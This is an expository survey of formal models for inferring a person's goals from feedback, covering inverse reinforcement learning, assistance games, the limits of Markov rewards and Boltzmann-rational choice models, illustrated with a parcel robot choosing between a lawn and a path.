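# Choosing a formal model of human-AI interaction for inferring goals from human feedback

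## What an interaction model is and why one is needed

Inferring a goal from human feedback means working out what a person wants from what they did. They may have demonstrated a task, picked the better of two outcomes, pushed a robot's arm aside, switched a machine off or written down a score for the machine to maximise. Behaviour alone does not show why the person acted that way, so the system's builder has to supply an explanation in mathematical form. This explanation is the interaction model, the full set of assumptions about who acts, who observes what, and how the human's feedback depends on the goal. Here, "goal" means the reward function (a rule that assigns numbers to what happens, higher being better) that the human has in mind and the AI system does not know, which many authors call the true reward.

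Engineers infer goals from human feedback because people are poor at writing their goals down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Learning the goal from behaviour avoids that mistake, but a wrong interaction model can lead the system to infer a wrong goal from good feedback. A mismatch between the assumed model and the way the feedback really arises is usually called misspecification.

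### The lawn and the path

A robot has a parcel to deliver and two ways to go. The lawn takes 2 minutes and the path takes 5. Its owner has one of two goals. Goal S counts minutes only. Goal L counts minutes and adds 6 for damage to the lawn. Both goals count costs, so the rewards are negative, and their sum over a trip (the return) comes to:

| | Lawn | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Goal S | −2 | −5 |
| Goal L | −8 | −5 |

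The example is a simplified version of one in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), where an engineer wants her robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can.

The robot starts with a probability of one half for each goal. The two routes then have the same expected return, because the lawn averages (−2 − 8)/2 = −5 and the path returns −5 under either goal. Choosing the wrong route loses 3 whichever goal is true. This loss is the regret, the difference between the best possible return under the true reward and the return the robot actually gets. A robot that knew the goal would average −3.5, so full knowledge raises the expected return by 1.5 per delivery. Because the routes are tied, even weak evidence about the goal is enough to decide between them.

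Now the owner carries a parcel across the lawn while the robot watches. It is tempting to conclude that the owner has goal S. Bayes' rule shows what that conclusion takes for granted:

P(goal | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the prior, here one half for each goal. The factor before it is the human choice model, the assumed probability of each human response given the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide each goal's product by the total for all goals to make the results add up to 1. Here is what a single crossing of the lawn implies under six choice models.

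| Assumed owner | P(lawn given S) | P(lawn given L) | P(S given lawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better route | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the better route nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Often forgets about the grass | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Picks a route at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crosses the lawn out of habit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always takes the worse route | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The owner did the same thing in every row, but the probability of goal S ranges from 0 to 1. Without a choice model, there would be no number to put in the last column.

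The calculation also needs the probability that an owner with goal L would cross the lawn, although the robot may never meet such an owner. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies robots that help people without knowing their goals, explains more generally that a robot's belief after seeing an action depends on the human's entire policy, because the policy determines how likely the action was under each goal. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the choice model can be replaced with one that makes different assumptions about the human. This changes the likelihood function but not the rest of Bayes' rule.

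The robot cannot learn both how the owner chooses and what the owner wants just by watching for longer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour does not split uniquely into a planning algorithm and a reward function. An owner who always crosses the lawn may be a competent planner with goal S, a hopeless planner with goal L, or someone acting out of habit with either goal. More deliveries would not help the robot tell these owners apart, because all of them cross the lawn every time. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either, because it cannot separate the true planning algorithm and reward function from other pairs that lead to high regret.

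They argue that the robot needs a simple "normative" assumption that does not come from the observations. In the example, this can be as modest as assuming that the owner takes the better route more often than not. A long enough record of lawn crossings then points to goal S, though the record cannot confirm the assumption.

### States, policies and beliefs

Most interaction models start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the decision-maker sees the state in full. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, it has six parts:

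- a set of states, each written s
- a set of actions, each written a
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s
- a probability distribution over starting states
- a reward function R(s, a, s′)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" refers to the transitions: the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the course of events s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, whose return is

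G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The delivery example has two states (parcel waiting, parcel delivered), two actions and deterministic transitions. A whole trip is a single step, so γ has no effect. If each minute were a separate step with a penalty of 1, and γ were 0.9, the path's total penalty would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or 4.10, instead of 5. Some papers, including a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, omit γ and stop the process after a fixed number of steps.

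The same paper points out that an MDP determines the best behaviour once it has a reward function, but does not specify where that function comes from. The interaction model fills this gap. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes this for learning from demonstrations. The learner knows every part of the MDP except the reward and perhaps the transition probabilities, and instead has a model of how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. Factors that are the same under every goal cancel out in Bayes' rule. For example, the probability that a given street is icy cancels out when inferring what the owner wants, as long as that probability does not depend on what the owner wants.

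Often the decision-maker does not see the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by adding a set of signals and the probability of each signal in each state. The decision-maker keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every signal and chooses its actions based on it. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* notes that a POMDP reduces to an MDP if the signal always reveals the state exactly.

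Partial observation can represent an unknown goal as well as physical limits such as a bad camera or a shut door. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) treat the goal as a part of the state that the assistant cannot see and that stays the same for a whole episode. They call the result a hidden-goal MDP. It can be thought of as a set of ordinary MDPs, one per goal. The assistant is acting in one of them but cannot tell which, and the human's actions give it evidence about the goal. For the parcel robot, there are two MDPs, one for S and one for L, and the belief is a single number, the probability of S.

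### What a model has to settle

Every interaction model answers five questions, if only by default.

- What is the goal a function of? Skalse and colleagues attach rewards to transitions, the 2017 paper on reward design attaches them to states, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, to whole trajectories. The choice limits what the robot can conclude. If the reward depended only on the final state, "parcel delivered", both routes would earn the same and the model could express neither S nor L.
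- How does the human choose? This covers the options that the human had as well as the skill in picking among them. Jeon and colleagues treat all feedback as a choice from a set of options, which may be explicit (two videos side by side) or implicit (everything the person could have done). They warn that a designer can get an implicit set wrong. If roadworks had closed the path that morning, the owner's walk across the lawn would carry no information about the goal. For the skill, the usual assumption is a Boltzmann-rational human, for whom better options are exponentially more likely.
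- What does each party see? In a hidden-goal MDP the assistant sees the world and the human's actions, and only the goal escapes it. The human's view may be narrower than that. An owner who judges deliveries from indoors, by arrival time, will praise the lawn route even with goal L.
- Who acts? An AI system that only receives feedback is a learner, and one that also acts alongside the human is an assistant. Fern and colleagues let the two take turns and give the human a fixed policy, which need not be a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in their 2016 paper, object that this makes the human part of the environment and leaves out the incentive to teach. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee will do it slowly and point out where the spare beans are, which no efficient coffee-maker would bother to do.
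- Can the AI system change the feedback? Suppose the robot shuts the garden gate. The owner takes the path from then on, and a learner that ignores its own part in this will count every trip as evidence for goal L.

A designer can make a wrong assumption about how the human and the robot interact without ever stating it. For example, a designer whose software infers a goal from a log of deliveries has assumed that the robot's behavior did not affect the log.

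### A short history

Control theorists have studied a version of the problem, called inverse optimal control, since the 1960s; Bajgar and colleagues cite work by Kalman from 1964. In AI it goes back to Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. An introduction on LessWrong gives two of Russell's reasons. Nobody can inspect the reward functions of humans and animals directly, and a machine learning a task from a demonstrator may benefit from learning the demonstrator's reward as a step towards it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, developed IRL for MDPs and found a problem they called degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions all make the observed policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir applied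 Bayes' rule to IRL in 2007. In the same year, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published a first version of their assistance model, a POMDP with the user's goal as its hidden state, and Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named the class hidden-goal MDPs. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) followed in 2016. It models the human as a second player who shares a reward function with the robot but is the only one who knows it. Such games are now also called assistance games. A year later, inverse reward design (IRD) applied the same reasoning to reward functions that people write by hand, treating a written reward as behaviour to interpret with its own observation model.

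### Goals that a robot can safely confuse

Failing to identify a goal does not always matter. A third goal, M, counts minutes and adds only 1 for the lawn. The return is now −3 for the lawn and −5 for the path, so the lawn is the better route under M, as it is under S. An owner who always takes the better route behaves identically under both goals. Neither goal is identifiable, because even unlimited feedback of this kind would not single it out, but the robot loses nothing, since it crosses the lawn either way. More generally, Skalse and colleagues say that ambiguity, the set of goals that would all produce exactly the same feedback, is harmless as long as every goal in the set leads to the same outcome in the task at hand.

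How much a robot can learn, and whether that is enough, therefore depends on both the choice model and the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human who is still finding out what is good, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks to zero, it can do nearly as well as the viewer by simply betting on whatever the viewer chose last. In the simplest setting, with a single state, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the bound on the viewer's total regret. But no method can reliably predict the sizes of the rewards, because for any method there is some viewer of this kind on whom its total error grows in proportion to time.

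If the viewer's choices instead become Boltzmann-rational in the long run, mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so the frequency of each mistake indicates how much reward it loses. The same authors prove that an observer who knows the viewer's reliability and the sum of the rewards can estimate the rewards themselves more and more closely by counting the choices. An owner who chose this way would stray onto the path a little more often with goal M than with goal S, because the mistake reduces the reward by 2 instead of 3.

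That extra knowledge is useless to a robot that will only ever choose between the lawn and the path. It becomes useful if someone lays a gravel track that takes 2.5 minutes and spares the grass. The lawn still scores higher under S (−2 against −2.5), but the track scores higher under M (−2.5 against −3). If the owner's goal is M, a robot that had settled on S because it fitted every delivery so far would cross the lawn and score 0.5 less on each trip than if it took the track.

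## Deciding what the goal is a function of

Before any feedback arrives, the designer decides what a reward may depend on. A goal that depends on anything else has a prior probability of zero, so no amount of feedback can lead the system to infer it.

| Reward depends on | Written | What it cannot express about deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| The state reached | R(s) | A liking for one route, if both end in "parcel delivered" |
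| State and action | R(s, a) | A penalty only for crossings in which the wheels skid |
| The transition | R(s, a, s′) | A penalty for crossing the lawn twice in one day |
| The whole history | R(h) | A wish about what the robot could have done but did not |

Rewards on states, actions and transitions are Markov rewards, because they depend only on the present step. R(s, a) can rank policies the same way as R(s, a, s′) by averaging the reward over possible next states. For example, if one crossing in three ends in a skid and each skid carries a penalty of 18, a flat penalty of 6 per crossing gives the same ranking. That penalty would be wrong in a garden with firmer ground, where the robot would skid less often. What a reward can express also depends on how states are defined. If "robot on the lawn" is a state of its own, R(s) can express goal L after all.

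*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it rewards outcomes and leaves the means open, in contrast to objectives that score actions directly, as in training by imitation. A consequentialist objective can reward a cure for cancer that nobody yet knows how to find. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what she wants. One condition is that optimising an arbitrary reward function in the agent's world turns out far worse than acting at random. This is plausible for an agent that can rearrange the world, but not for a robot choosing between two routes.

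The discount factor γ also affects what the learner infers. Suppose trampled grass turns brown 20 minutes after the robot sets out, and the penalty applies then. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 per minute weights the penalty by 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it sees the owner choose the path as the better route, it must infer that the penalty is greater than 18. Without discounting, any penalty above 3 would explain the same choice. Using one γ for everything is a further assumption, since an owner may discount minutes steeply and damage to the grass hardly at all. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) finds that no Markov reward consistently combines objectives that are discounted at different rates.

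### A task that no Markov reward captures

Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually takes for granted what Richard Sutton named the reward hypothesis. It holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined this by separating the task a designer has in mind from the reward function that conveys it. They define a task in three ways:

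- A set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses it if every acceptable policy has the highest possible expected return and every other policy has less.
- A partial ordering of policies, which can say that some are great, some passable and some terrible. The expected returns must come out in the same order.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that the halfway point within twenty".

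Naming only the best policy would leave the others unranked, so an agent could not tell whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

For each kind of task, they found an example that no Markov reward expresses. It translates easily into deliveries. The robot now carries one parcel in the morning and one in the afternoon. Its battery lasts for 8 minutes of travel a day, and the grass recovers from one crossing a day but not from two. Two trips by the path take 10 minutes and drain the battery, and two across the lawn ruin the grass. One of each is fine, in either order. The state records only whether it is morning or afternoon. Write m for the morning's reward and a for the afternoon's:

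| Morning, afternoon | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn, path | m(lawn) + γa(path) | Yes |
| Path, lawn | m(path) + γa(lawn) | Yes |
| Lawn, lawn | m(lawn) + γa(lawn) | No |
| Path, path | m(path) + γa(path) | No |

The returns of the two acceptable days have the same sum as the returns of the two unacceptable days, so no choice of rewards and γ can give both acceptable days higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

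If the battery were larger and the owner objected only to two crossings, a reward of 1 for each trip by the path and 0 for each crossing would rank the day with two crossings last. But no Markov reward can do that and also make the other three days equally good.

Abel and colleagues also give a test for whether any rewards can express a task. A policy's expected return is a sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. A task therefore becomes a list of linear inequalities, and a linear programme either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist. The researchers ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some sets failed, and more failed as the acceptable policies grew less alike. *The syntax and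 semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible task. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single trip and two routes, rewards can make either route best or both equal.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Any single deterministic policy is easy to express by rewarding the action it prescribes in each state. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a stricter standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. They argue that the ranking of imperfect policies matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

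They first prove that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose the robot can take the lawn, the path or the 2.5-minute gravel track, and its owner puts the grass first and uses minutes only to break ties. She prefers the track to the path, but she prefers the path to a policy that almost always takes the track and has any chance of crossing the lawn, even one in a million. No single Markov reward can represent these preferences. It would have to give the track a higher return than the path, and as the chance of a crossing shrinks, the mixed policy's return approaches the track's and eventually exceeds the path's.

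Markov rewards can also fail to capture risk aversion. Many people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The sure option then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories identically, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. Taking the square root preserves the ranking but isn't a change of that kind, so no Markov reward can have a return that is the square root of another's. There are exceptions when the environment rules out most trajectories, as with a single delivery.

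The paper's last class, modal tasks, covers wishes about what is possible. For example, an owner may want a robot always to be able to return to its charging dock, whether or not it does. A designer who knows the garden can penalise every spot from which the robot can't return. But if someone then builds a ramp beside the cellar steps, the robot can return from the cellar and is still penalised for being there. No single reward function gives the right ranking in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no difference.

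### When a Markov reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. The first four of their five axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
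- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The owner who puts the grass first violates continuity. An owner who wants the quickest deliveries with at most one lawn crossing in ten violates independence, because she prefers always taking the path to always crossing the lawn, but also prefers crossing one time in twenty to never crossing.

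These four axioms guarantee a utility u for every history. The reward for a step could then simply be the change in u that it brings, but computing that requires a complete memory of the past. For a Markov reward, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It makes the utility of a history h that opens with step t come out as

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them but never reverse it. The two-parcel owner fails here. After a morning on the lawn she wants the path, and after a morning on the path she wants the lawn.

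Under the theorem, a Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold. The theorem does not show that anyone's goals satisfy them, and Skalse and Abate consider axioms of this kind difficult to use in practice. A model can still be workable when one axiom is relaxed. For example, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an older result that dropping continuity gives rewards with several components in strict order of priority. Optimal policies for such rewards keep many of their familiar properties.

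### Putting history into the state

The standard repair is to include history in the state. If the state records the morning's route, the two-parcel problem has three decision points: the morning, an afternoon after the lawn, and an afternoon after the path. A reward of 1 for taking a different route in the afternoon then gives both acceptable days a return of γ and the other days a return of 0.

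Recording the full history in the state greatly increases the number of states. A week of 14 deliveries has 14 decision points if the state only counts deliveries, but 16,383 if it lists every earlier route. A learner that watches for a year sees 728 deliveries, so it would have no evidence about most of those states.

The designer can avoid most of this by storing only what the goal depends on. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a reward machine as a small finite-state machine that runs beside the MDP, changes state when certain events happen and determines the reward. The number of combined states is at most the product of the two state counts, so 100 locations and a three-state machine give at most 300 states. A reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count, like the number of times the robot has visited a place. To handle attitudes to risk, *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory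 in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the running total of reward to the state and proves that a policy using only the state and this total can match the results of any policy that uses the full history.

The memory can also be learned from data. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, and describes algorithms that learn which past events to track. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) trains a recurrent neural network on labelled trajectories and gives the network's internal memory to the agent as part of the state.

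A larger class of goals also contains more goals that fit the same behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If utility can be any function of the history, "likes apples more than oranges" fits these purchases no better than a function that gives 1 to this exact sequence and 0 to all others. So it makes sense to add memory one feature at a time, and only when there is a reason for the goal to depend on that feature.

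Keeping objectives separate sometimes avoids the need for memory. The two-parcel owner wants to stay within two limits, 8 minutes and one crossing, and the total time and total crossings are each a sum of Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. It is less clear that switching to another formal language helps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that temporal logic (formulas about what happens always or eventually) and Markov rewards can each induce rankings of policies that the other cannot.

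### Whether people have a single reward function

All these repairs assume that the person can compare any two outcomes, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. Someone choosing between a democracy in which she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete in this way. A single number per outcome cannot represent a gap, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

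Gaps and ties lead to different behaviour. If the owner is indifferent between the lawn and the path, she should prefer the lawn once it becomes ten seconds faster. If she cannot weigh minutes against grass, the extra ten seconds will not give her a preference. A learner that sees her choose each route half the time will infer a tie, and so will choose the lawn to save the ten seconds. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behavioural data cannot separate incomparable values from indifference or uncertainty. Adding a "cannot compare" button would help only if people could reliably tell these apart in themselves.

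Spizzirri (2026) takes the argument further in *The Specification Trap*. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there is no correct weighting to discover. He argues that the usual reply, keeping several objectives and accepting that some options are incomparable, only postpones the problem because the system must eventually act. It will then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which does not scale.

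How serious this problem is depends on the job. A system that moderates millions of posts can't ask someone about every hard choice, but a parcel robot that faces two a year can. And if the owner herself cannot rank two options, it is hard to call an arbitrary choice between them a mistake about her goal. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor, and directs his argument at autonomous systems whose specification no longer changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise would still use reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. They also concede that a full list of comparisons between histories would express everything but take up far too much space and give little guidance in new situations.

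Bowling and colleagues reply to a related objection, that people are too irrational for the axioms. They say that stating a goal is different from pursuing it, so clumsy behaviour does not show that the goal itself breaks the axioms. This reply does not answer the argument that the goal itself has gaps, though they note that versions of utility theory without completeness exist. In practice, the designer of a learner has to choose whether its model can return "no ranking" as an answer. Allowing this makes sense when a wrong ranking would have serious consequences and the owner is available to ask.

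### Signs that the reward class is too small

A learner whose class of possible goals is too small still returns an answer, often a confident one. Suppose the two-parcel owner takes the lawn first on half of all days and the path first on the other half. Each route then appears half the time in both the morning and the afternoon, so a learner with a Markov reward and no memory infers that she has no preference, and more data only increase its confidence. If the robot then picks routes at random, it will ruin the grass or drain the battery on half of all days.

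A designer can detect this error from the record. If she did not care, she would use the same route twice on about half the days, and the chance of never seeing this in 20 days is about one in a million. In general, the warning sign is that choices in the same state depend on earlier events. A designer can check for this by adding one feature of the past, here the morning's route, and seeing whether predictions improve on days not used for training. An improvement does not prove that the goal depends on history, because the owner may alternate out of habit or respond to something the robot cannot see, such as wet ground.

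If people state rankings directly, the linear programme can check whether any Markov reward fits them. One careless answer can make the check fail, so the designer should ask again about the conflicting comparisons before enlarging the class. The class may also be too small if each of two gardens has a reward that fits it but no single reward fits both. Abel and colleagues prove that such tasks exist, and modal goals produce the same pattern.

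To test for preferential gaps, the designer can improve one option slightly and ask again. If the owner still picks each option about half the time, she either has no ranking of the two or chooses carelessly. Her choices in easy comparisons, such as between a short, dry path and a long, muddy one, help the designer tell which.

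## Turning human feedback into evidence about the goal

A reward function scores the robot's behaviour, but most feedback is not robot behaviour. A push on the arm or a press of the off switch has no return of its own, so Bayes' rule cannot use it until the designer decides how likely it was under each goal. Jeon and colleagues offer a general recipe for this, which they call reward-rational choice. It has three ingredients:

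- A choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done.
- A grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory of the robot, or to a probability distribution over trajectories.
- A Boltzmann-rational human, who judges each option by the return of the trajectory it maps to.

Together they give the probability of any piece of feedback c under a reward function r:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

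The sum runs over every option c′ in C. The term r(ψ(c)) is the return of the trajectory that c stands for, or the average return if c stands for several. β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
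| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Reward and punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person expected it to do |
| Switching off | Press the switch or do nothing | Press: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Do nothing: the full planned trajectory |
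| Initial state of the world | Every state the robot could have found on arrival | All human trajectories that end in that state, equally weighted |

Some of these groundings are less obvious. Punishment maps to what the person expected because people in experiments reward and punish relative to their expectations. The initial state counts as feedback because people have acted on the world before the robot arrives. An untrodden lawn beside a worn path is evidence for goal L even if the robot has never seen anyone walk there.

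Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the weak assumption that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by some fixed amount on average. Of the distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution requires the fewest further assumptions about how the person chooses.

### The parcel example

The owner carries one parcel by the path while the robot watches, and her choice set is the lawn and the path. The two likelihoods are:

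P(path | L) = exp(−5β) / (exp(−5β) + exp(−8β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3β))

P(path | S) = exp(−5β) / (exp(−5β) + exp(−2β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(3β))

At β = 1 these likelihoods are 0.953 and 0.047. The two goals started out equally likely, so the probability of goal L is now 0.953. At β = 0.1 the likelihoods are 0.574 and 0.426, so the probability of L is only 0.574.

Each trip by the path multiplies the odds of L by exp(3β), and each trip across the lawn divides them by the same factor. At β = 0.1, the robot needs ten more path trips than lawn trips to reach 0.953. An owner with goal L and this β takes the path only 57% of the time, so reaching that surplus takes about 67 deliveries on average.

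Switching off works the same way, once the designer has assigned a value to standing still. Suppose the robot is about to cross the lawn, the owner switches it off, and an undelivered parcel carries a penalty of 7 under either goal. At β = 1, an owner with goal L would switch the robot off with probability 0.731 and an owner with goal S with probability 0.007. The probability of L rises to 0.991, higher than after the demonstration, because an owner with goal S would lose 5 by stopping the robot. But if the designer leaves out the penalty for the undelivered parcel, standing still returns 0 and is better than both routes under both goals. Switching off then raises the probability of L only to 0.53.

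To combine several pieces of feedback, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, using a separate β for each kind if necessary. This assumes the pieces are independent once the goal is fixed. If the owner takes the path ten times out of habit, the robot will count the same evidence ten times. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses can itself be evidence. An owner who switches the robot off when she could have nudged it onto the path probably thought a nudge would not be enough.

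### How reliable to assume the person is

Many researchers set β to 1 or some other fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this choice matters. They simulated people giving demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands in small grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colour of each cell. To estimate β, they gave each simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces. When the feedback was very noisy, using the fitted β led to much lower regret than using β = 1, and to about the same regret as using the true β.

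Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If a person always makes the best choice, the true reward fits the feedback as well as any other reward, whatever β the learner assumes. But the probability of a mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. For example, an owner with goal L might cross the lawn once by accident. Under goal L, the learner gives this a probability of 0.43 at β = 0.1, 0.047 at β = 1 and about 0.0001 at β = 3. At β = 3, this single mistake leads the learner to assign almost all its probability to the wrong goal.

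Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who cannot estimate β well to guess low. This is good advice if the robot loses little by being cautious. Suppose the robot has seen one trip and can ask the owner for her goal, which takes half a minute. If the true β is 0.1 and the robot assumes 1, it acts without asking and loses 0.78 more on average than it would by asking. If the true β is 1 and the robot assumes 0.1, it asks needlessly and loses 0.36. But if asking takes a full minute, the losses are 0.28 and 0.86, so guessing low is the worse error.

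The researchers also ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

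The best type of feedback to request also depends on β. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. But Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are unreliable, comparisons can be more informative from the start, even if people are equally unreliable at both types of feedback. This is because a noisy demonstrator picks from a huge set of trajectories, many of which reveal little about the goal, whereas a comparison can present two options that distinguish well between possible goals.

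### Comparing six kinds of feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. They tested six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between two such groups. Each dataset had either 10,000 segments of 50 steps or 10,000 groups. For each kind of feedback, they trained a neural network to predict reward and then trained an agent on its predictions, repeating this with five datasets and random seeds.

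With error-free feedback, some kinds of feedback trained agents that matched the expert in three environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did better in one swimming task. When the researchers added noise, descriptions were also more robust than ratings and comparisons. Averaging the predictions of all six reward models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but no better than the average kind in a walking task.

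All of this feedback came from software that knew the true reward. A description, for instance, was the average true reward of a group of situations, which a person might find very hard to estimate. The experiment shows how much an algorithm could learn from each kind of feedback if people could provide it, so it is weak evidence for asking people for descriptions instead of comparisons.

It also showed that an agent can perform poorly even when its learned reward closely tracks the true reward, as happened in one environment. In another, the learned reward tracked the true reward poorly but the agent performed well. To learn from demonstrations, Metz and colleagues treated each one as preferred to a random trajectory. This worked better than treating the same demonstrations as preferred to other imperfect attempts, so the results depended on the assumed alternatives.

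### Options the person did not have

For most kinds of feedback other than comparisons, the designer has to guess the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

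The experiments measured the effect of assuming the wrong choice set in four grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in her own choice set, and the robot interpreted it as if she had chosen from a different set. The table gives the robot's average regret over 24 trials for each kind of error, compared with a robot that knew the right set. Negative numbers mean that the error happened to help.

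| Robot's assumed set | Person had the best option | Person lacked the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | 0.04 | Cannot occur |
| Too large | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly added | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes about the choice set did little harm. The average was 2.06 because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In these cases, the person has only a few bad options and picks the best of them, but the robot leaves out her other options and compares her choice only with better ones. Her choice then looks like the worst one available, and the robot infers the opposite of her goal.

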